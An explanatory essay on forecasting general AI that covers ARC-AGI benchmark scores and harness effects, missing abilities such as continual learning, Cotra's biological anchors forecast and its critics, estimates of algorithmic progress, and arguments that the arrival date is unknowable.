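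The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the competitions, says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of about ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but people also fell well short of 100% in ARC Prize's own data for version 2, succeeding in 66% of their attempts at a test grid. A machine can therefore outscore most people well before it reaches 100%.

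### How the scores rose

The winning program in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. Its author had written a library of simple operations on grids, and the program tried sequences of them until one turned every example input into the right output. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three but a trillion sequences of six, so the search quickly becomes impractical as puzzles need more steps. Together, that year's entries solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by similar methods. Nearly half of the test may therefore have needed little abstract reasoning.

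Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best ARC score rose only to about 34%. This was the strongest evidence for Chollet's claim about scaling.

The next gains came from methods that adapt to each puzzle. Test-time training takes an already trained network and trains it a little more on the puzzle's own examples, often with rotated or recoloured copies. This reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called the unclaimed grand prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Later that month, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000. Most of the extra money went on sampling 1,024 answers per puzzle instead of 6. The preview showed that AI could solve most of the puzzles, though o3 was not the cheap, open solution the prize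 required.

Scores fell almost to zero on version 2. By May 2025, o3 had reached only 3.0%, and Chollet and his colleagues regard anything under 5% as little more than noise. Sixteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.0% for the company's newest model.

| System | Main method | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber, 2020 | program search | 17% | 1.6% |
| ARChitects, 2024 | test-time training | 56% | 2.5% |
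| o3 (medium), May 2025 | long reasoning | 53% | 3.0% |
| NVARC, November 2025 | generated puzzles, test-time training | | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, late 2025 | long reasoning | | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | repeated refinement | | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | long reasoning | | 95.0% (OpenAI's figure) |

The figures come from different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. Costs also varied widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harness built by the company Poetiq raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. NVARC scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. Harnesses like Poetiq's take advantage of the fact that a system can check a proposed rule against an ARC puzzle's examples before it answers, which is not possible in most office work.

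Some very small systems also did surprisingly well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights and improves its answer by running the same network repeatedly, scored 45% on version 1 and 8% on version 2. CompressARC, which has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, solved 20% of version 1 in about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming GPU. Nobody thinks these systems are generally intelligent, so their results support the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

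Training on ARC-like puzzles may have helped large models. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. ARC Prize believes something like this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model grids containing only numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but weak evidence that it was trained on millions of imitations, since thousands of web pages discuss the public puzzles.

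### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A player who finished only the first level of every game at human speed would have scored 6.7%. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

ARC Prize at first refused to use harnesses for its official scores because it held that a general intelligence should not need special help. Its own tests supported this decision, since a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers who built such harnesses had seen a few of the public games, so the harnesses partly relied on their understanding of those games. High scores on the public games mean little for the same reason. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*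 lists a self-reported 100% from July, and ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

OpenAI objected that the official setup was not neutral either. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had only its past moves and some brief notes to work from, and had to work out the game again each turn. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold no more than about 42 grids.

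OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of dropping old messages, it used compaction, in which the system summarises a long record and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. Neither setting gives the model hints about the games.

For Astra, ARC Prize ran both kinds of test on hidden games. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter adds the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are the two settings above. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for six levels of reasoning effort:

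| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra needed a great deal of reasoning to do fairly well without its memory features, but hardly any with them. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the adapter with no reasoning effort beat the Standard harness with maximum effort by 34 points. The adapter runs also cost less, and used about half as many tokens in games that Astra solved both ways.

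The title of TNW's article goes too far, however. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the same Standard harness, so most of the rise to 62.7% came from the model. The memory features alone had raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, on easier games. Astra's 99.9% needed both a better model and some quite simple software that let it remember what it had worked out. A more elaborate harness does not always help. ARC Prize found that the best run of one prize-winning entry to the 2026 competition had all the extra machinery switched off.

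The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, which makes its score suitable for comparing models with each other. The adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because human testers remember their own thoughts between moves. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

### Why ARC Prize does not call it general intelligence

In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong.

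It still does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and it had said at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score would not prove that. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, the same action always has the same effect, and a successful tester needed only about eight minutes. Most people do little work like this. Astra also cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester, though such prices have tended to fall quickly.

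Astra's result also calls for caution because nobody outside OpenAI knows what it trained on. If its training included thousands of invented games in the style of version 3, its efficiency on the hidden games would be less the result of quick learning than it appears. ARC Prize has raised the same concern about earlier versions of the benchmark. It deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it.

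### Six abilities that critics still miss

Critics who think general intelligence needs new ideas often name six abilities that current systems lack: generalisation, data efficiency, continual learning, hierarchical planning, learning from video, and reliability. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) cites a different list of six, which includes causal reasoning and abstract concepts and shares only generalisation and continual learning with the first.

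Many researchers agree that something is missing. In a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The result is hard to apply to 2026 because it is unclear whether training models to reason counts as a current approach. If it does, Astra's progress is evidence against the majority. If not, the majority may have been right, and researchers have since found one of the missing ideas. The survey does not establish which abilities are missing.

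*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues published in October 2025, defines general intelligence more specifically, as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the total can mislead, since a system that remembers nothing from one day to the next could still score 90.

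ARC-AGI was built to test **generalisation**, and Astra's result on hidden games is the best so far. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues still argued that models, unlike people, reason well only in fields their training covered. That contrast is probably too strong, because people also reason badly about subjects they know nothing about. A sharper test would check whether a system can reuse a rule it has just worked out. *PotARCin* (2026) does this by asking models to apply an ARC puzzle's rule in several related ways, all of which a person who understood the rule should manage.

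**Data efficiency** can refer to how much experience a system needs in a new task or how much data it needs in training, and critics and defenders often have different meanings in mind. Within a new game, Astra needed less experience than people did, but a language model needs a huge amount of text before it can play anything. Llama 3 trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, while a child has heard perhaps 100 million words by age 13, over 100,000 times fewer. A test of training efficiency would train a model from scratch on as many words as a child hears and compare its language with a child's. Defenders reply that evolution did some of the equivalent work for the child. That is partly true, but the genome is far too small to contain anything like a training set.

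**Continual learning** means that a system keeps learning after its developers have finished training it. A test would be to give an agent a job for a month and then compare it with a fresh copy. Defenders of scaling like to quote Richard Sutton's essay on the value of computation, but he is one of the strongest critics of language models on this point. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they imitate what people say, have no goals of their own in the world and do not learn from the results of their actions.

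Astra's results on version 3 of ARC are partial evidence against the critics. Astra discovered goals for itself, and when ARC Prize let it write code, it built a model of one game and a tool to check that model's predictions against what happened. It was learning from consequences, at least for the length of a game. But its weights didn't change, and whatever it learned was in its notes. Hendrycks and his colleagues regard such long records as a workaround that hides the lack of real long-term memory. That might not matter in practice if the notes work, but the critics' case looks strongest here, because nobody has yet shown that notes work as well as human experience over months on a job.

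**Hierarchical planning** means breaking a large goal into smaller ones, at several levels. A good test would be a project of several weeks in which something changes halfway, to see whether the agent revises only the affected parts. The Bun port was that large, but Sumner designed the workflows, so a person did the top-level planning. Moonshot's trained orchestrator divides up tasks itself, but these are much shorter. Yann LeCun, who for many years led AI research at Meta, argues that real planning requires a "world model" that predicts the effects of actions, and that predicting the next word will not produce one. Anthropic's researchers found some evidence against this in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it planned one line ahead by selecting possible rhyme words before it began the second line.

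**Learning from video** is LeCun's proposal for obtaining a world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which he and his colleagues presented in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting an abstract description of the missing parts instead of every pixel. After another 62 hours of robot recordings, it could direct robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down. On IntPhys 2, a test of telling possible events from impossible ones in videos, most models of that year did little better than guessing, while people were nearly always right. People blind from birth reason as well as anyone else, so general intelligence cannot require learning from video, though it might require some contact with the physical world.

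**Reliability** matters most in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, compared with 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. LeCun has used this arithmetic to argue against language models in general. If each token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 16,000-token chain would avoid this about once in nine million attempts.

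Models do produce good answers from chains that long, so one of his assumptions must be wrong, probably the assumption that mistakes are permanent. Chollet and his colleagues quote reasoning in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution breaks a condition and looks for a different solution. External checks, such as the million in Bun's test suite, also help. Reliability is still a serious problem where nobody can easily check the result or undo the damage. Testing it properly would require running the same realistic task thousands of times and counting the failures. ARC scores don't measure this, because they are averages over a few dozen games in which a player can try again.

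### Whether the list gets shorter

Pamela McCorduck, co-author of the book on the Fifth Generation that McCarthy reviewed, complained that whenever a machine learned to do something, critics answered that it was not thinking. Chollet replied in 2019 that the critics had a point, because a chess program can play well without the general intelligence a person needs to learn the game. By the same reasoning, it is fair to replace a test that machines pass by a shortcut, as they did with part of ARC's first version by using program search.

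Replacing a test is harder to justify when machines pass it in the intended way. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this "highly speculative". The foundation now describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target, and is considering tests of open-ended innovation and AI self-improvement. Few people could pass a test of innovation, so failing one would not show that a machine lacks ordinary human ability.

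The list of missing abilities has therefore both shrunk and changed. Solving unfamiliar puzzles from a few examples was on it in 2019 but no longer belongs there. Data efficiency is still on it, mainly because training takes so much data. The complaint that systems need too much data to learn a new game no longer holds. There has been little progress on continual learning. Since critics can add items as well as remove them, the number left is a poor measure of how far away general intelligence is. It would help if critics said in advance what would make them remove an item. For continual learning, they could ask for an agent that, after a month in a job, does it clearly better than a fresh copy given the same notes.

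## The biological anchors forecast of 2020 and the speed of software progress

Forecasters can measure computing power and project its growth, but they can't turn a list of missing abilities into a date. The most detailed forecast based on computing power is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimates when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much effect as the Industrial Revolution, for example by raising the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra published the report as a draft and expected to revise it.

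Her method expresses the missing software as an amount of computation. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020 and a few more years of work on them, then assumed that better methods would reduce this amount at a steady rate. If she was right, a forecaster needs to know how fast methods improve but not what the future methods will be.

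### From a brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times Moravec's. She guessed that a transformative model would need ten times more than the brain, or 10¹⁶, because the AI designs of 2020 seemed less efficient than the brain's.

To estimate the number of weights, she looked at existing networks, which do roughly 1 to 100 operations per weight each time they run. Judging by how fast people read and react, a model working at human speed would run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. From these ranges she settled on about 30 operations per weight per second. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 740 times as many as the largest Llama 3 model has.

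The computation needed for training is then

*F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α,

where *F* is the number of operations per second of experience, *P* is the number of weights, and *K* × *P*^α is the number of training examples. Cotra took α to be about 0.8, so a model with twice as many weights needs about 1.74 times as many examples. It also does twice as much arithmetic on each, so training takes about 3.5 times as much computation in total.

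*H* is the horizon length, the amount of experience a model needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback after every word. If it were learning to handle customer service calls and could only be judged at the end of each call, *H* would be a few minutes, and training would take hundreds of times as much computation. Some abilities might need far longer horizons. Evolution selected people for learning new skills quickly, and each round of selection took a generation. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

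### The six anchors

Cotra used three ranges of horizon length for a brain-sized network and added three other comparisons with biology. She gave each of the six "anchors" a probability:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical training compute (operations) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Learning is about as efficient as a person's | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
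| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | between short and long | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too little | | 10% |

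The lifetime anchor starts with the computation a brain does in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because networks learn much less efficiently than children. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated that about 10²¹ small animals were alive at any time, and that each had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which does 10,000 operations a second. Over the 10¹⁶ seconds or so since neurons first appeared, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

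The genome anchor uses the same formula as the brain-sized networks but only 750 million weights, one for each byte of the human genome. (The figure in the table comes from scaling down the long-horizon estimate.) Cotra doubted that researchers could design anything so compact. If they could, a model with the learning ability of a mouse might have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020, yet nobody had built one.

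Cotra used a similar argument against all the low estimates. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations and cost about $1 million to train. If that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would probably have built it already. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷.

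She made clear that the probabilities are her personal judgements. The typical figures for the computing requirement run from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹, a factor of 100 trillion. The method can still be useful despite this range, because computing power grows exponentially and a huge difference in the requirement therefore makes a much smaller difference to the date.

### When the computation becomes affordable

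Suppose the required computation is *G* times what is available today. If the computation that developers use grows *c*-fold a year and better methods make each operation *a* times as useful, the gap closes after

log *G* / log(*c* × *a*)

years. For a gap of a million and fivefold growth in computation, this takes 7.4 years if methods improve 1.3-fold a year and 5.1 years if they improve threefold. Making the gap ten times larger adds only 1.2 years in the first case and 0.9 in the second.

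Cotra's version is more complicated because she did not expect growth to continue at the same rate. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, she expected the computation a dollar buys to double every two and a half years and to level off after a millionfold improvement. She expected the cost of the largest training run to rise to at most 1% of the biggest economy's yearly output. She also expected better methods to halve the required computation every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

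The cap on spending, one per cent of America's output, was about $210 billion in 2020, some 200,000 times the cost of AlphaStar. Once developers reach the cap, their spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at perhaps 3% a year. On Cotra's assumptions, that growth, cheaper hardware and better methods together increase effective computing power only about 1.8-fold a year, so each further factor of ten takes about four years.

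Cotra's combined forecast gave a 10% chance that somebody could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blog post *Biological Anchors*. The total can never exceed 90%, because she assumed that transformative AI would not come this century if even the evolution anchor was too low. Her own median was 2050. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance for the next few years, because developers would also need data, testing and regulatory approval. She thought it underestimated the chance for the distant future, because somebody might have found a quite different method by then.

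The result depends heavily on the inputs. Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, put forecasts from 80 "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting contests, into Cotra's model. With these inputs, the model gave a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100, while Cotra's own inputs gave about 46% by 2050. Some of the superforecasters' figures, made two years after Cotra's, were already wrong by 2023.

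### Yudkowsky's objection

Cotra's biggest assumption is that the methods of 2020, given enough computation, could produce transformative AI at all. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written mostly as imaginary conversations. In one, set in 1988, he tells Moravec that his prediction of strong AI by about 2010 cannot be reliable. Moravec had estimated how fast a computer must be to match a brain, but nobody knew how to turn that speed into intelligence.

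Defenders of Cotra can say that Moravec forgot the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky answered that she was in the same position, because the first successful design might use computation so differently that its number of weights or training examples would be useless for forecasting. It might also include a large part that isn't a neural network. He doubted that the brute-force route existed, and suspected that a GPT model scaled up to brain size would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

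This resembles Allen and Greaves's argument about missing software, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that general intelligence was far away. He thought Cotra's dates were probably too late, because researchers would find a cheaper method long before anyone could afford hers.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the estimate was a limit and was never supposed to identify the method. If a costly route would work, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one by the time somebody can afford it. Cotra had made the same argument in her report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he calls this limit a "soft upper bound" and says that something close to the GPT design, with decades of further innovation, would be a strong contender.

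Karnofsky's reply is a good answer to the claim that nobody can forecast the date of an undiscovered method. A forecaster who knows of one slow way to build general intelligence can estimate roughly the latest date it will arrive, even if someone may find a faster way. But that estimate fails if the slow way wouldn't work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would.

The evidence since 2021 mostly favours Karnofsky. The best models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so Cotra's quantities still describe them. But much of the progress since 2024 has come from training models to reason at length. Yudkowsky's prediction was about scaling up GPT with the training methods of its day, and nobody has tested exactly that at brain size.

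Yudkowsky also pointed out that AI forecasters habitually put general intelligence about 30 years away, as Cotra did. Karnofsky answered that his own median estimate was 40 years, and that he knew several people who had read the report and expected general intelligence within 15. This range partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, but it also shows how much readers' forecasts can still depend on their other opinions when they use the model.

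### Revisions and a retrospective

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, included faster progress than she had expected and a greater chance that training with short horizons would be enough. She also used a lower bar for what counted as transformative, which explains part of the ten-year shift.

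A 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using an analysis by John Crox based on figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's 2020 assumptions implied that effective compute (computation adjusted for better methods) would grow 3.6-fold a year. The measured rate was 10.7-fold, combining 3.6-fold growth from more computation with threefold growth from better methods.

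The biological anchors forecast was fairly close on spending and hardware prices, but it did not account for training runs getting longer. Its largest error was the assumption that methods would improve by only 30% a year, which accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale.

The difference in growth rates matters at least as much as the choice of anchor. If effective compute started at 10²³ operations in 2020 and grew at a constant rate, it would reach the anchors in these years:

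| Anchor | Growing 3.6-fold a year | Growing 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime (10²⁷) | 2027 | 2024 |
| Short horizon (10³¹) | 2034 | 2028 |
| Long horizon (10³⁸) | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution (10⁴¹) | 2052 | 2037 |

The later dates in the right-hand column are not realistic, because developers would have to use billions of times as much physical computation as in 2020. But spending is still growing fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Those figures cover all of its computing, including serving customers, so they don't measure how fast single training runs are growing.

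The earliest date in the table, from the lifetime anchor, can be checked against Llama 3, which was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 2024. If methods had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, matching Llama 3 with 2020 methods would have taken about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, three times the typical figure for the lifetime anchor. Llama 3 did not transform the economy, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected.

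Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to her model allows for AI that speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson divided research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating them all. Other people have rerun his model. Crox used Epoch AI's growth rates and got a date of about 2030. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* also gets full automation of the economy around 2030, with a conservative estimate of 2035, but it compares growth of 12-fold a year with an original assumption of 2.5-fold.

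*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats Cotra's date as about twenty years too late and notes that 2030 fits the current mood. That agreement is weak evidence, since neither general intelligence nor transformative AI has arrived. Many people would also call a system generally intelligent long before it made the economy grow by 20% or 30% a year, so a forecast of general intelligence by 2030 does not contradict Cotra's forecast of such growth around 2050. The retrospective is more convincing about her inputs, which people can check.

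### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that classify photographs. They found that a network from 2019 could match AlexNet's performance with about 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered the rate to about 1.3-fold because researchers had been working directly on that benchmark, which they could not do for transformative AI.

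Her reasoning was sensible, but it led her in the wrong direction. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that the measured speed of software progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. AlexNet's performance was impressive in 2012, but it soon became easy to match, and the easy improvements ran out, while researchers working on the best language models had more improvements left to find.

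Researchers usually measure progress in training methods for language models by comparing models trained in different years. If one model needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain score and another, trained a year later, needed 3 × 10²⁴, methods have improved threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls this "software progress" because it includes better training data. It estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more.

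*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates that look closer together. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues estimated about threefold from the prices of open models, after removing the effect of falling hardware prices. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Amodei's figure is a guess and Gundlach's is based on prices instead of training compute.

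*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives an estimate at the other extreme. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's performance. Later developers have an advantage because they know that this performance is possible and may be able to train on the earlier model's answers. A 60-fold yearly fall in the computation needed to catch up therefore does not mean that the best model improves each year as if it had 60 times as much computation.

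Reasoning models make software progress even harder to measure. A model that writes a long chain of thought may match an older one after much less training, but use far more compute for each answer. If researchers count only training compute, they record an efficiency gain even when total compute has gone up.

The computation a new method saves can also depend on the size of the model. Suppose a method halves the computation required for a small model trained with 10¹⁸ operations, and that this factor doubles each time training compute grows tenfold. At 10²⁵ operations, the method would reduce the required computation by a factor of 256. A university group testing small models would therefore report a much smaller improvement than a company would see when training the largest ones. Part of the gain from replacing recurrent networks with transformers may have grown with scale in this way.

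If many improvements work this way, the formula for closing the gap needs a correction, because it multiplies growth in computation by improvement in methods as if the two were independent. If part of the improvement appears only because models keep getting bigger, it will slow when spending does. Forecasts that assume methods will keep improving threefold a year after the spending boom ends would then give dates that are too early.

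For a gap of a million and fivefold growth in computation, the range of estimates has this effect:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 7.4 |
| 1.7-fold (photograph classifiers) | 6.5 |
| 3-fold | 5.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.5 |
| 60-fold (catch-up only) | 2.4 |

The dates vary much less than the rates, so a forecaster who is very unsure how fast software will improve can still give a fairly narrow range of dates if she knows how large the gap is.

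### Abilities with no trend to extend

Nobody knows how large the gap is, and measurements of algorithmic progress cannot show it. They compare how much computation two models need for a task that both can do. If no existing model can do a task with any feasible amount of computation, there is no earlier figure to compare with.

The first ARC-AGI puzzles were nearly such a case, since larger models made little headway on them until test-time training and long reasoning arrived. Before then, a researcher measuring how much compute models needed to predict text would have seen steady progress but could not have known that the puzzles were about to become easy. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the arrival of reasoning models as a minor bend in the trend. That may be right for effective compute, but the effect on these puzzles was larger.

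Cotra recognised the problem and separated steady software improvements from breakthroughs that make an impossibly expensive training run feasible. Studies of past efficiency gains can help estimate the rate of steady improvement, but they don't provide a yearly rate for breakthroughs.

A forecaster can avoid the difficulty by arguing that the missing abilities will come with scale. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* makes a similar argument, that new algorithms and data matter mainly because they let developers make good use of more computation. Much of the history since AlexNet supports this view. Reasoning models also support it in a way, since they use extra computation to produce better answers.

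Continual learning is a harder case. If it improves steadily as models get bigger and their notes get longer, Cotra's method can include it, perhaps as a longer horizon. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the method can estimate when developers could afford to use the idea, but not when somebody will think of it.

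## Seventy years of forecasts and the view that the date is unknowable

People who say that nobody can know when general intelligence will arrive could mean three things. They may mean only that nobody can name the exact year, which few forecasters dispute. They may mean that nobody can give calibrated probabilities, where events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Or they may mean that forecasts carry no information about the date.

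The calibration of forecasts about general intelligence is hard to check because its first arrival is a single event. A forecaster may have a good record on other questions, but readers still have to judge how relevant that record is to this one.

### Predicting a discovery before anyone makes it

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that new knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict new knowledge, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history.

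The argument is strongest against predicting what a discovery will be, but someone forecasting general intelligence doesn't need to know how it will work. Meta, for example, forecast Llama 3's score on a science test without knowing which weights training would produce. Popper also accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and many AI forecasts are of this kind.

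His argument has more force if general intelligence depends on an idea nobody has had. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of work and money, from "insight". People predict grind fairly well. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, rarely miss their release dates by a huge margin. But mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from the 19th century, and they at least know what they want to prove. Armstrong and Sotala add that a forecast based on computing power is only as good as the argument that no new insight is needed, and that forecasters often don't give this argument.

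In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that even inventors often cannot foresee their own inventions. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that "fifty years" often means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the invention is fifty years away or two.

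In both cases, the invention came earlier than predicted. Fusion researchers have made the opposite mistake for decades, predicting fusion power too soon. Fermi's 90% confidence doesn't show that he was badly calibrated, since one in ten such statements should turn out wrong.

Yudkowsky has better evidence from a conference panel, where most of the prominent AI researchers agreed that general intelligence was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was 50% to 60%, and within months a paper reported about 70%. If the panelists had based their confidence about the distant future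 on a model of progress, they should have found the two-year question easier.

A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up, so the rolls never give any warning. But someone who knows the die can still work out that the chance of a 1 in the next ten rolls is about 40%. If discoveries arrive this way, nobody can know the date, but forecasters can still give calibrated probabilities. This is difficult for general intelligence because nobody knows the chance per roll.

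### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for estimating an unknown chance of success. If every possible value of that chance is equally likely at the start, and the first *n* attempts all fail, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2).

AI research is often dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so it has had 70 years without producing general intelligence. By Laplace's rule, the chance of success next year is 1/72, and the chance of failure is 71/72. If next year fails too, the chance of failure in the year after is 72/73, and so on. Over ten years, most of the numbers cancel:

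71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/81, or about 12%.

The rule has an obvious weakness. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of general intelligence in the first year and almost 99% within 70 years. Tom Davidson dealt with this in his 2021 report on "semi-informative priors". He replaced the initial 50% with a much lower figure, around 1 in 300, based on how often other ambitious research has succeeded. If the chance of success on the first attempt is 1/*k*, the chance of success in the next *m* attempts after *n* failures is

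*m* / (*k* + *n* + *m* − 1).

With *k* = 2, this is Laplace's rule.

Davidson also varied what counts as an attempt. Counting months instead of years makes little difference, but counting researchers' work or computing power does, because both have grown so fast that recent years contain far more attempts than the 1960s did. The last row of this table assumes that the largest training runs have grown tenfold 20 times since 1956 and will do so five more times in the next ten years:

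| Start | One attempt is | Chance on first attempt | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | a year | 1/2 | 12% |
| 1956 | a year | 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1956 | a year | 1/300 | 2.6% |
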